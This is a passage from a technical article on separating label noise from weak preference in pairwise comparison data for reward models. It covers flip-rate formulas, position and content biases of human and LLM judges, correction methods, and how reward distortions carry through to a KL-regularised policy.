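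The true answer can also be in dispute. Okabe and colleagues had ten experts judge the same 200 pairs of crystals and compared the votes with a numerical score. If the score were right and the experts erred independently, two experts with error rates ε₁ and ε₂ would disagree with probability ε₁(1 − ε₂) + ε₂(1 − ε₁). Actual disagreement was lower for 44 of the 45 pairs of experts.

This suggests that the experts shared a criterion that the score missed, but uneven difficulty can produce the same pattern, because experts tend to err on the same hard comparisons. In simulations with uneven difficulty and no shared criterion, the count reached 44 in 4 to 9 percent of runs. The size of the shortfall was stronger evidence, because it averaged 7.5 percentage points, against 3.6 in the simulations, and none of the 400 runs matched it.

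Errors that annotators share make labels look cleaner than they are. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies the Dawid–Skene method to language models that judge factual claims. When two models accept the same false claim, the method can treat their agreement as evidence that the claim is true and underestimate their errors. Human labels can fail in the same way. If a script swaps the two responses before any votes are stored, every vote on that pair is reversed and the judges still appear to agree.

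## When many comparisons or other evidence can separate noise from weak preference

One sign of label noise is that apparent gaps don't add up. When judges compare all three pairs among summaries A, B and C, listed from best to worst, flips make the apparent gap between A and C smaller than the sum of the apparent gaps between A and B and between B and C. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and every label has the same chance of flipping, the size of the shortfall determines the flip rate.

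### A formula for the flip rate

Write s₁₂, s₂₃ and s₁₃ for the recorded margins of preference of A over B, B over C and A over C. Each margin equals (1 − 2ε) tanh(Δ/2) for its own pair. The hyperbolic tangent has an addition rule:

tanh(x + y) = (tanh x + tanh y) / (1 + tanh x · tanh y).

Let x and y be half the gaps from A to B and from B to C, and replace each tanh with the corresponding margin divided by 1 − 2ε. One factor of 1 − 2ε cancels, which leaves

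s₁₃ = (s₁₂ + s₂₃) / (1 + s₁₂s₂₃/(1 − 2ε)²).

Solving for the flip rate gives

(1 − 2ε)² = s₁₂ · s₂₃ · s₁₃ / (s₁₂ + s₂₃ − s₁₃).

With true gaps of 1, 1 and 2 and a flip rate of 10 percent, the margins are 0.3697, 0.3697 and 0.6093. The numerator is 0.0833 and the denominator is 0.1301, so the quotient is 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, which gives an ε of 10 percent. The negative root gives the other solution, 90 percent. The three rewards must all differ, because a tie between any two makes the formula zero divided by zero.

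The denominator is a small difference between larger numbers, so it is very sensitive to sampling error. One test for flips compares the sum of the apparent gaps for A–B and B–C with the apparent gap for A–C. With n comparisons of each pair, the variance of the difference between the sum and the A–C gap is about 1/n times the sum of 1/[q(1 − q)] over the three pairs. The last column of the table shows the n at which the expected difference equals two standard errors when 10 percent of labels flip.

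| True gaps | Sum of the two smaller apparent gaps | Apparent gap A–C | Comparisons per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 and 1 | 0.794 | 0.776 | 162,000 |
| 1, 1 and 2 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 3,300 |
| 2, 2 and 4 | 2.83 | 2.05 | 150 |

These numbers of comparisons give only a 50% chance of detecting the flips, because the observed difference falls below its expected value half of the time. An 80% chance takes about twice as many comparisons. For small gaps, the shortfall is proportional to the cube of the gap, so halving the gaps from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number of comparisons needed by almost 50.

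The test of the apparent gaps is a safer guide than the standard error of the estimated flip rate. With 3,300 comparisons per pair in the middle row, that standard error is about 3.4 percentage points, which puts a flip rate of 10 percent almost three standard errors from zero. This overstates the evidence for noise, because clean data with similar win rates would have smaller true gaps and a standard error nearly twice as large.

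Real comparisons show how little a few hundred labels can do. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reprints the choices of 303 Vienna students between universities where they might spend a semester. Leaving out ties, London beat Paris by 186 to 91, Paris beat Milan by 121 to 59, and London beat Milan by 221 to 56. The formula gives a flip rate of 6 percent, with a standard error of about 21 points. For London, Barcelona and Stockholm it gives minus 12 percent, because London's lead over Stockholm happens to exceed the sum of the two smaller steps. (The standard error treats the comparisons as independent, although the same students judged every pair.)

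### A flatter curve without flips

Collecting more labels cannot remove the difficulty that many increasing curves besides the logistic could link reward gaps to preferences. The older Thurstone model, as Cattelan explains, uses the cumulative normal curve, which approaches 0 and 1 faster than the logistic curve at large gaps.

Symmetric flips in effect replace the logistic curve with a flatter one. Judges who never misclick but whose preferences follow this flatter curve would produce the same label probabilities for every pair. So would a population in which a share ε of judges have the opposite preferences to everyone else. Those judges prefer A with probability 1 − σ(Δ), so averaging over the population gives exactly the flip formula.

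The three-response formula therefore measures a departure from the logistic curve, and the developer has to assume that flips caused it. The rows below differ only in the process that produced the labels. In each row, A beats B in 68.5 percent of their labels, and B beats C in the same percentage of theirs.

| Process behind the labels | A beats C | Flip rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, 10% flips | 80.5% | 10% |
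| Logistic curve, no flips | 82.5% | 0% |
| Normal curve, no flips | 83.2% | −5% |
| Cauchy curve, no flips | 79.3% | 14% |

The Cauchy curve approaches 0 and 1 very slowly, so judges still disagree even about lopsided pairs, and the formula wrongly counts their disagreement as flips. The normal curve has the opposite effect and can make the formula underestimate the flip rate. If judges follow the normal curve with gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations and 4.4 percent of labels flip, the formula gives a flip rate of zero.

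It is also hard to check which curve is right. In *choosing between logit and probit models*, Giles (2016) describes Chambers and Cox's 1967 tests for telling a logistic curve from a normal one, and reports that such tests need relatively large samples to have much power.

Many linked comparisons do determine a good deal without any assumption about the curve. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies preference data in which both the rewards and the curve are unknown. Suppose two different reward functions, each with its own curve, fit the same data. Then each gap under the first must be some increasing function m of the gap under the second. Gaps add up under both, so

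m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. If the data cover enough triples of responses to the same prompt, the rewards are therefore identifiable up to a zero point for each prompt and one common scale, because changing the curve can offset a change in scale. Similarly, *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that in logistic models with several experts, comparisons determine the rewards and each expert's level of trust only up to a rescaling.

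Kallus does not discuss flips, but the argument extends to symmetric ones because the recorded probability still rises with the gap. A developer who estimates the curve's shape from the data could recover the relative sizes of the gaps despite the flips. The fitted curve might level off near 90 percent, but the developer could not tell from the curve whether this was because of misclicks or because a tenth of judges really disagree.

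### Why lopsided pairs matter most

Within the Bradley–Terry model, most of the evidence about the flip rate comes from pairs on which nearly everyone should agree. Suppose for a moment that the developer knows the true gap. The Fisher information that one comparison carries about ε is then

tanh²(Δ/2) / [q(1 − q)].

Comparisons with larger reward gaps carry more information about the flip rate. When judges are close to unanimous, almost every contrary label is a flip, but in a close call flips are hard to tell from honest disagreements. A tie carries no information about the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10 percent, one comparison at a gap of 4 carries as much information as 9 comparisons at a gap of 1, or 37 at a gap of 0.5.

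Unfortunately, lopsided pairs are also where the logistic assumption matters most. The Bradley–Terry model implies that only 0.25 percent of judges prefer the worse response at a reward gap of 6. If 3 percent really do, a fit that assumes the logistic curve will count most of their labels as flips.

### Estimating the flip rate and the reward scale together

Okabe and colleagues estimated the flip rate of their crystal experts together with the scale of the reward. The experts judged which of two materials had the flatter electronic band, a feature of its energy levels. The reward network's gaps have no fixed unit, so the researchers modelled the probability of a recorded label as

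ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(scale × fitted gap),

where the fitted gap is positive if the network agrees with the label. They trained the network on four-fifths of the comparisons, froze it, and estimated ε and the scale on the remaining fifth, rotating the fifths so that every comparison served once as a test.

If the scale is small, a label that contradicts the network probably comes from a close comparison. As the scale goes to infinity, the model predicts every judgement with certainty, so the best-fitting flip rate is the share of labels that contradict the network. The fitted scale can drift towards this extreme when the network orders nearly all the held-out pairs correctly. To prevent this, Okabe and colleagues placed a bell-shaped prior on the logarithm of the scale, centred on a preliminary value. A prior describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and this one makes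 very large scales implausible unless the data strongly support them.

A second prior favours low flip rates. It has a mean of 10 percent, is densest at zero, and puts only 6 percent probability on rates above 25 percent. It probably had little effect on the estimate for the expert labels. A rough calculation from the width of the final interval suggests it lowered that estimate by about 0.3 percentage points.

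The researchers ran their check on 2,714 comparisons, deliberately reversing labels at four rates. They repeated the procedure with a cruder measure of the gap.

| Labels reversed | Estimate from the network's gaps | Estimate from the cruder gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

The first set of estimates rises with the true rate, though the last estimate is almost 8 points too high. Its 95 percent intervals contain the true rate in all three cases with reversed labels. The estimate for clean labels cannot be exactly zero because the method allows only rates above zero.

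The cruder gaps came from a common shortcut for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in many steps. The shortcut estimates how strongly a model favours one crystal over another from its errors at a single, randomly chosen step. This makes the measured gap random, so some pairs appear to have a large gap in the wrong direction and their correct labels look reversed. This added 18 to 21 points of noise. When no labels were reversed, the procedure using these cruder gaps still gave 193 labels a more than 95 percent chance of being reversed. With the network's gaps, it gave no label more than a 33 percent chance.

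For the expert votes, the cruder gaps would have raised the estimate from 5.0 to 20.0 percent. A high estimated flip rate can therefore mean that the reward model is poor, even when the labels are good. The interval of 0.8 to 9.2 percent is also too narrow to cover every source of error, since it was computed as if the fitted network were correct and the comparisons were independent.

In another test, Okabe and colleagues trained a second network on labels computed from crystal vibrations, so none were flipped. The network misordered 5.4 percent of 6,662 held-out pairs, but the estimated flip rate was 0.9 percent. The scale absorbed most of the mistakes as if they were close calls, although computed labels involve no close calls. The estimate was close to the true rate of zero because the network's errors resembled Bradley–Terry randomness, which need not happen with other data.

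The method builds on a more general one by Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026), in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*, which estimates the share of bad data without describing what bad data look like. Fujisawa and colleagues show that this approach underestimates the share when bad data overlap with what the model expects. For one common choice of loss, the estimate tends to

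true share × (1 − ρ/C),

where ρ measures how typical the bad data look under the model and C how typical the good data look.

Preference labels overlap heavily because a flipped label is still one of the same two labels. With the tuning constant that Okabe and colleagues used, the expression gives a share of about 4 percent for a pair with a 90 percent majority and a 10 percent flip rate, and zero for a tied pair. They modelled each flip as a reversal, which avoids this particular bias.

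### Pairs with known answers

A developer can also create lopsided pairs, for example by mixing in comparisons between a good summary and gibberish. If every judge would choose the good summary, the share of wrong labels estimates the flip rate without a reward model or curve. Researchers studying food stamps can similarly use official records to estimate how often survey answers are wrong.

Check pairs need far fewer labels than the three-response formula. With m check labels, the standard error of the estimated flip rate ε is √(ε(1 − ε)/m). At a flip rate of 10 percent, about 80 check labels give a standard error of 3.4 points, while the three-response formula needs about 10,000 labels across the three pairs to achieve the same precision when the gaps are 1, 1 and 2. About 900 check labels would reduce the standard error to one point.

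The first of the method's two assumptions is that judges are unanimous on the check pairs. If they aren't, the method overestimates the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10 percent, 11.4 percent of the labels are wrong when the true reward gap is 4, and 19.5 percent are wrong when it is 2.

The second assumption, that labels flip as often on check pairs as on ordinary ones, is harder to defend. A script that swaps two columns flips easy and hard pairs equally often, but a tired judge may make more mistakes on hard ones. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018), an economics working paper, observes that people may choose quickly and accurately when one option is better in every respect, even if the difference in value is small. Someone who skims two long answers and confuses them might still spot gibberish at once. Check pairs would then miss much of the noise in the rest of the dataset.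 More realistic check pairs, such as a correct answer against one with a planted error, reduce this problem but make unanimity less certain.

### Response times

People usually take longer to choose when two options are close. If judges split 70 to 30 on a pair but answer as fast as they do on pairs with a clear winner, the split is more likely to come from flipped labels than from a weak preference.

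Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this regularity to drop assumptions about the curve. They start from a known result that choices alone give no information about which option has the higher average value if the randomness can take any form. In their example, people choose between a sure payment of 1 and a 5 percent chance of 20. Attitudes to risk vary, and 60 percent take the sure payment, but the lottery has the higher average value because the people who choose it prefer it more strongly than the others prefer the sure payment.

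Their model assumes that people always choose faster when the difference in value they feel at that moment is larger, though the exact relationship can be unknown. A then has at least as high an average value as B if, at every time t, at least as many of the choices made by t favour A as favour B. Slow choices of B indicate that the people who chose it preferred it only slightly.

This test still works under symmetric flips if they don't change the recorded time and are equally likely for fast and slow answers. Flips then multiply A's lead at every time t by 1 − 2ε, which cannot change its sign. But the test shows only which response is better, not how often labels flip. The model also has no separate category for slips, so it treats a fast misclick as a strong momentary preference for the wrong response.

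A further theorem in *Time Will Tell* comes closer to replacing the logistic curve. It assumes that the random part of the difference in value has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, without specifying which. Suppose judges have compared A with C and B with C, and that most prefer B to C and even more prefer A to C. To predict how often A would beat B:

1. Find the time by which half of all B–C comparisons have ended in a choice of B.
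2. Take the share of all A–C comparisons that have ended in a choice of A by that time.

That share is the predicted probability that A beats B.

Flips break this prediction, so a mismatch with direct comparisons of A and B could in principle reveal them without any logistic assumption. With logistic randomness, gaps of 1, 1 and 2, and a 10 percent flip rate, the predicted share is 69.1 percent and the recorded share is 68.5 percent. That difference is only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2 in the logistic test, so dropping the assumption about the curve makes an already weak signal weaker.

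Response times for language model data also depend on the length of the responses and the speed of the person comparing them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that their criterion still works for a broad class of models when independent random variation affects the times, but reading time isn't independent in this sense because it depends on the responses themselves.

### Inferred strength of preference

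*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption about such signals. It sorts comparisons by a signal of preference strength, such as a fast answer, but only within groups where the signal should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's answers. It assumes only that, within a group, a stronger signal tends to accompany a larger reward gap. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to comparisons higher in the order, while keeping each recorded winner ahead of its loser. A comparison in a group of its own contributes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

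In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched the accuracy of an ordinary fit while using 61 to 83 percent as much data. In the two noisy settings, about 8 percent of the simulated choices were errors, but the choice models generated these errors themselves, and no labels were flipped afterwards. The simulations therefore do not test whether the method can distinguish label noise from weak preference.

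The results on MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons of chatbot responses, depended heavily on which signal of preference strength was used. The researchers tested the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. Using agreement among each pair's four annotators raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Using annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times did poorly, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, which included rating separate qualities and justifying their choices, obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

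Agreement among judges was the most useful signal for training, even though it cannot separate noise from weak preference. Agreement helps because the method uses it only to order the pairs, and at any constant flip rate below one half, judges agree more often, on average, about pairs with larger reward gaps.

In principle, stated strength is more promising for that purpose. If a script swaps the winner and loser after a judge reports a clear preference, the rating stays "clear" while the direction reverses. When most judges clearly prefer one response, a few equally clear votes for the other would then suggest flips, although a minority with different tastes would produce the same pattern.

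The design of the rating form affects which choices a misplaced click can reverse. Okabe and colleagues collected choice and strength in a single click, on a seven-point scale from "clearly A" through a tie to "clearly B", and used only the choice. On such a scale, a click that lands two points off can turn a slight preference for A into a slight preference for B, but it cannot reverse a clear one. Such slips would mostly affect close calls, so lopsided pairs and clear ratings would not show how common they are.

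## Noise that favours one side or one kind of response

Some errors affect votes for one response more often than votes for the other. Suppose judges compare summaries A and B on a form that opens with A already selected. If 20 percent of the judges who prefer B forget to change the selection, their votes go to A, while every vote from a judge who prefers A is recorded correctly. This is asymmetric noise, and describing it takes two error rates instead of one flip rate.

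### Two error rates

Let α0 be the probability that a vote for the second-listed response enters the dataset as a vote for the first, and α1 the probability of the opposite error. With A listed first, a label for A is either a vote for A that survived or a vote for B that did not, so

q = (1 − α1)σ(Δ) + α0(1 − σ(Δ)) = α0 + (1 − α0 − α1)σ(Δ).

If both rates equal ε, this is the formula for symmetric noise. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, studied the same problem for yes-or-no outcomes such as survey answers. They showed that the errors multiply every marginal effect by 1 − α0 − α1. For comparisons, the marginal effect is the change in the probability of a label per unit of reward gap, and differentiating q gives

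dq/dΔ = (1 − α0 − α1)σ′(Δ).

The two rates can be far apart. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) describes an application to a US survey that asked whether people had changed jobs. The estimated error rate was 6 percent for people who had kept their jobs and 31 percent for those who had changed. These rates would shrink estimated marginal effects to 63 percent of their true size. The method requires the two rates to add up to less than 1, the same condition that Hochstedler Webb and Wells use to rule out the mirror solution.

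### A shifted point of indifference

Unequal rates also move the reward gap at which the labels split evenly. Setting q to one half and solving for the gap gives

Δ = log[(1 − 2α0)/(1 − 2α1)],

provided that both rates are below one half. For the form with the preselected answer, this is log 0.6, or −0.51. A first-listed summary that is worse by anything up to 0.51 therefore wins most of the labels. If the two summaries are equally good, the first gets 60 percent of the labels and appears to be better by 0.41.

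| True lead of the first-listed response | Labels for it | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 21.4% | −1.30 |
| −2 | 29.5% | −0.87 |
| −0.51 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0 | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 90.5% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 4.23 |

The distortion is larger when the second-listed response is better. If it is much better, the first-listed response's apparent lead levels off at −1.39, because the form records a fifth of the votes for the second response as votes for the first, even when judges are unanimous. If the first-listed response is much better, its apparent lead is only slightly too large, because there are few votes for the second response to misrecord.

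Unlike with symmetric noise, the majority of labels can therefore favour the worse response, and collecting more labels for the same pair in the same order would only reinforce the wrong answer.

A reward model cannot represent the shift as an effect of position, because a response's position on the form is not one of its inputs. If the developer always lists a new model's responses first and an old model's second, the fitted rewards include the shift, and the new model's responses look better than they are.

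### Showing pairs in both orders

When the form lists B first instead, the probability of a label for A becomes α1 + (1 − α0 − α1)σ(Δ). If half of the judges see each order, the average is

q = (α0 + α1)/2 + (1 − α0 − α1)σ(Δ),

which is exactly the formula for symmetric noise with ε = (α0 + α1)/2. For the form that loses 20 percent of the votes for the second response, the equivalent flip rate is 10 percent. A tie looks like a tie again, and a gap of 2 shrinks to 1.42 in either direction.

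If a coin toss decides the order for each judge, every pair has this average probability even with a single label, so the developer doesn't have to show every pair twice. The coin toss has to come before the judgement, because shuffling the stored pairs afterwards leaves the same winner and loser in each record.

Recording the order also lets the developer estimate the difference between the two error rates directly, because A's win rate when listed first minus its win rate when listed second equals α0 − α1, whatever the reward gap. The average of the two error rates determines how much the estimated reward gaps shrink, and this average is as hard to separate from weak preference as any symmetric flip rate.

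### Judges that prefer a position

Developers often use language models as judges, whose verdicts can depend strongly on the order of the responses. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four such judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times, and so reversed their verdict, on between 24 and 53 percent of the pairs. Reversals can also come from ties, since a judge that decides ties at random would reverse itself on half of them without favouring either position. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case, in which a judge chose the first response in more than 99 percent of its judgements on pairs shown in both orders.

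Liu and colleagues do not treat position bias as misrecorded votes. In their model, the first position adds a fixed amount β to the log-odds, so a judge prefers A with probability σ(Δ + β) when A comes first and σ(Δ − β) when it comes second. (Their model also gives each judge its own sensitivity, the counterpart of 1/T, which is set to 1 here.) Averaging over both orders again makes a tie look like a tie, but it does not produce symmetric flips. Near a tie, it multiplies the gap by

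1 − D²,

where D is the judge's rate of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus its rate of choosing the second. A judge that picks the first response 90 percent of the time has a D of 0.8, so only 36 percent of a small gap survives. Flips at a rate of 32 percent would shrink small gaps equally, but they do something quite different to large ones:

| True gap Δ | Apparent gap, position bias averaged over both orders | Apparent gap, 32% flips |
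|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 4.49 | 0.75 |

Unlike flips, averaged position bias shrinks small gaps by a larger proportion than large ones, because a judge with a fixed bonus for the first position still picks the second response if it is good enough. The estimated gap has no ceiling, and for large gaps the reduction approaches a constant 1.52.

How much a modest order effect shrinks the estimated gap between responses depends on its cause. If the first of two equal responses wins 60 percent of the labels, averaging over both orders leaves 80 percent of a small gap when the cause is votes misrecorded by the preselected form, but 96 percent when it is a fixed bonus. Lopsided pairs can be used to distinguish the two causes. At a gap of 4, moving the better response from second to first place raises its win rate by 20 percentage points with the preselected form,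 but by only 1.5 points with the bonus.

The bonus model predicts the shrinkage well for the language-model judges that Liu and colleagues studied. They estimated position effects on one set of prompts and then, on other prompts, compared each judge's fitted sensitivity with and without a position term. Across 15 judges, the logarithms of the observed and predicted sensitivity ratios had a correlation of 0.99. Averaging each judge's verdicts over both orders did not remove the shrinkage, and left Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity at 54 percent of its position-adjusted value.

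The alternative to averaging is to estimate β together with the rewards. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* when this is possible. If we go around a loop of comparisons and add up the log-odds in favour of each response over the next, the rewards cancel. The sum is then β times the difference between the number of steps in which the response earlier in the loop was shown first and the number in which it was shown second. If that difference is nonzero for some loop, the data determine β. The shortest such loop is one pair shown in both orders, but three responses also suffice if each pair is compared once, in either order.

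The condition fails for the new and old models. If every comparison pairs a new response with an old one and lists the new one first, each loop alternates between the two models and the steps cancel. The data then look the same whether they reflect a preference for the first position or a real advantage of the new model.

### What the equivalence lemma requires

Nishimori and colleagues prove a lemma that appears to make all this care about order unnecessary. It treats asymmetric noise in reward modelling as equivalent to symmetric noise. If π is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the first-listed response, the equivalent flip rate is

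πα1 + (1 − π)α0.

The proof starts from the fact that swapping the two responses in a record and reversing the label leaves the loss unchanged, because the score of the pair only changes sign. Nishimori and colleagues then imagine swapping each stored pair in this way with probability one half, which gives both labels the same overall error rate, the one in the formula. *RewardUQ* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in reward models, uses the same symmetry to argue that preference data have no real distinction between positive and negative labels.

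The second step equates only averages over the whole dataset, but symmetric noise requires the same error rate for each pair. Suppose the preselected form always lists A first, and A's reward is 0.4 lower than B's. About 40 percent of judges prefer A, but A receives 52 percent of the labels. The lemma gives an equivalent flip rate of 12 percent, yet symmetric flips at that rate would leave A with only 42 percent. Swapping the order of the stored pairs cannot remove this difference because it doesn't change which response won. A model trained with any loss that follows the majority for this pair, including the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues recommend, will rank A above B.

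Both error rates in this example are below one half, as the lemma requires, so it is a counterexample to the lemma as stated. It also contradicts the proposition built on the lemma, that noisy and clean labels always give the same ranking of two reward functions by expected symmetric loss. Requiring every pair to appear in both orders would not be enough, because A would still win 51 percent of the labels if it came first in 95 percent of the comparisons.

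The lemma does hold if judges see each pair equally often in both orders and the error rates depend only on position. Then π is one half and the formula reduces to (α0 + α1)/2, which matches the average over orders.

Nishimori and colleagues illustrate the lemma with simulated pairs and error rates of zero and 50 percent, and show that the loss is the same before and after the swaps. That confirms the first step but doesn't test the second. Their experiments with digits and language models add only symmetric noise.

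### Annotators who favour one model

Nishimori and colleagues motivate asymmetric noise with the example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's, regardless of quality. If GPT-4 is listed first, every vote that should go to GPT-3.5 goes to GPT-4, so α0 is 1 and α1 is 0. But their noise model requires error rates below one half, so it excludes this annotator.

A more basic problem is that this noise is content-dependent, meaning that the chance of an error depends on a property of the responses, such as their source or length, rather than on their position. If the form lists GPT-4 second, the annotator still chooses it and the two error rates swap, so averaging over both orders does not remove the bias.

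Suppose 20 percent of annotators always choose GPT-4 and the rest judge on merit. If Δ is the true lead of the GPT-4 response, it wins with probability 0.2 + 0.8σ(Δ) in either order. This is the same formula as for the preselected form, so a tie again looks like a gap of 0.41, and a GPT-4 response that is worse by less than 0.51 appears to be better. Comparisons between two GPT-4 responses are unaffected. A reward model that can detect GPT-4's style can fit much of this pattern by adding a bonus to every GPT-4 response, but no single bonus fits exactly, because matching the labels takes a bonus of 0.25 when the GPT-4 response is better by 2 and 1.13 when it is worse by 2.

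Annotators might instead have a milder bias that adds a fixed amount b to the reward of any response from their favourite model. The preference probability is then σ(Δ + b), and the fitted rewards include the full bonus. The apparent reward gaps do not shrink or hit a ceiling, and they still add up correctly, so a test for flips based on three responses would find none. Unbiased judges who valued GPT-4's responses more highly by b would produce exactly the same labels, so comparisons alone cannot reveal the bias.

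Using judges that favour different sides can help, but has limits. Liu and colleagues include a term for judges that favour models from their own family, such as those from the same developer. They note that with only two families, this term can be impossible to separate from quality. Suppose every judge and candidate belongs to family X or family Y. Raising the scores of all X models, lowering the X judges' bonus for their own family and raising the Y judges' bonus for theirs can leave every predicted preference unchanged. The same verdicts could therefore reflect modest X models and X judges that favour their own family, or excellent X models and Y judges that favour theirs.

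Hiding the source of each response prevents annotators from favouring a source by name, but they can still favour a style they recognise. An annotator who picks the longer response when bored similarly biases the labels towards length.

### Flip rates that vary

Flip rates can also vary without favouring either response. Whether this matters depends on what the variation is connected with.

If the developer assigns annotators to comparisons at random, the recorded preference probability is the same as if they all flipped labels at their average rate, because that probability is linear in ε. If half of the annotators flip 5 percent of their labels and half flip 30 percent, the apparent gaps are those for a flip rate of 17.5 percent. Opposite position biases also average out. If half of the annotators flip 20 percent of their votes for the second-listed response and the other half flip 20 percent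 of their votes for the first, the result is symmetric noise at 10 percent.

Differences in the flip rate between prompts do not average out, because each prompt has its own responses. For example, labels might flip 5 percent of the time for cooking questions, which everyone understands, and 30 percent of the time for tax questions, which tire people out.

| True gap Δ | Apparent gap, cooking (5% flips) | Apparent gap, tax (30% flips) |
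|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.63 |
| Ceiling | 2.94 | 0.85 |

A true gap of 1 between two cooking answers looks larger than the gap between two tax answers, however large that gap really is. A reward model that can tell the topics apart will learn a compressed scale for tax and a wider one for cooking, as if people cared less about good tax advice. No single temperature or flip rate for the whole dataset can correct both scales. Randomly assigning annotators doesn't help either, because the prompts cause the difference.

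Errors may also be more common when two responses are alike. Nishimori and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis, which assumes that the noise does not depend on the pair. If labels flip 20 percent of the time at a gap of 0.5 but only 2 percent of the time at a gap of 4, the apparent gaps are 0.30 and 3.25. The small gap shrinks by 41 percent and the large one by 19 percent, whereas at a constant flip rate the large gap would shrink by the greater percentage.

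If a pair's flip rate is below one half and is the same for both responses, the majority of its labels still favour the better response, as with a constant flip rate. However, a model fitted to many pairs can rank some responses wrongly.

### Corrections that assume the wrong kind of noise

Correcting for symmetric noise can make a content-dependent error worse, even when the average error rate is right, because the correction enlarges every estimated lead, including a false one. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer, and 20 percent of annotators always choose the longer one. It wins 60 percent of the labels, and an ordinary fit puts it ahead by 0.41. About 10 percent of the labels are reversals of what the annotator would have chosen on merit, so a developer might reasonably correct for a flip rate of 10 percent. The correction turns 60 percent into (0.6 − 0.1)/0.8, or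 62.5 percent, and raises the false lead to 0.51.

Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, observed this kind of failure in real data. They matched answers to two US surveys about food stamps with official records from Illinois and Maryland, which they treated as the truth. In the larger matched sample, of 5,945 low-income households, about 26 percent of the households that received food stamps failed to report them, and 2.4 percent of the others wrongly reported receiving them. They then estimated how receipt depends on income relative to the poverty line and on the age of the head of the household, using a probit model, which has the normal curve instead of the logistic one.

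To test the corrections under ideal conditions, they first added random errors to the official records at these two rates. Ignoring the errors shrank the income coefficient by 21 percent, while correcting for them with the known rates left it within about 1 percent of its true value. When the correction had to estimate the two rates from the same data, it did poorly even under these conditions, and some runs missed the true coefficients by hundreds of percent.

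With the real survey answers, even the correction that used the known rates did harm:

| Data and method | Income coefficient | Age coefficient (50 or older) |
|---|---|---|
| Official records | −0.0060 | −0.41 |
| Survey answers, no correction | −0.0071 | −0.42 |
| Corrected with the known average rates | −0.0094 | −0.53 |
| Corrected with rates estimated from the answers | −0.0188 | −0.83 |
| Corrected with a predicted rate for each household | −0.0059 | −0.40 |

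The real errors were related to the households' characteristics. That relation alone pushed the coefficients away from zero, while the errors generally shrank them, so the two biases partly cancelled. The standard corrections removed the shrinkage but not the other bias. Estimating the error rates from the answers worked worst in this survey because it estimated that 61 percent of receipt went unreported, more than twice the true figure. In the smaller survey, the same method estimated almost no errors and so changed the coefficients very little.

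The last row of the table shows that a correction can work when it uses a good model of who makes errors. Meyer and Mittag had such a model only because official records told them which answers were wrong. The closest equivalent for preference data would be to have careful judges relabel a sample of comparisons without knowing the source of the responses. The developer could then see which kinds of pairs tend to be mislabelled.

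Xu and colleagues try to learn such a model without a trusted sample. Their method alternates between training a language model directly on comparisons and fitting a logistic regression that predicts each pair's flip rate. The regression's inputs are the response lengths, how predictable the text is to the language model, and the estimated reward gap. If a pair's predicted flip rate exceeds one half, training pushes the language model towards the recorded loser.

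The method clearly beat the alternatives in simulations. With 40 percent of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset flipped, a small model trained this way identified the better response in 70.8 percent of clean test pairs, compared with 54.1 percent for the best competing method. Without added flips, the lead was only 73.1 to 70.8 percent. The simulations flipped every pair that scored above a threshold in a logistic model of the same general form as the method's own. This suited the method because a regression can learn such a pattern, and tired annotators' errors may be less regular. The proof that the estimated flip rates converge also assumes that the model's preference predictions are already accurate.

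The method could not have corrected for the annotators who always choose the longer response. Its regression predicts the flip rate from the average length of the two responses and the size of the difference in length, but not from which one is longer. If two responses are equally good, any flip rate implies an even split of the labels, so the extra votes for the longer response can only raise its estimated reward. Letting the flip rate depend on which response is longer would allow a correction, but the comparisons alone would not show whether annotators were biased towards length or found the longer answers better.

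## What distorted rewards do to a trained policy

Developers mostly use a reward model to train a language model. Researchers call the language model a policy in this setting, because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage, and tries to maximise

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

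The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the reference, with strength β. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, the penalty keeps the policy near responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

The best policy has a closed form:

policy(response) = reference(response) · exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to 1. Call this policy π*. For any other policy, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(policy ‖ π*), and the divergence is zero only when the two policies match.

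Z cancels when we compare two responses. As *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) writes it, the log-odds of A over B under the trained policy are their log-odds under the reference plus

(reward of A − reward of B)/β.

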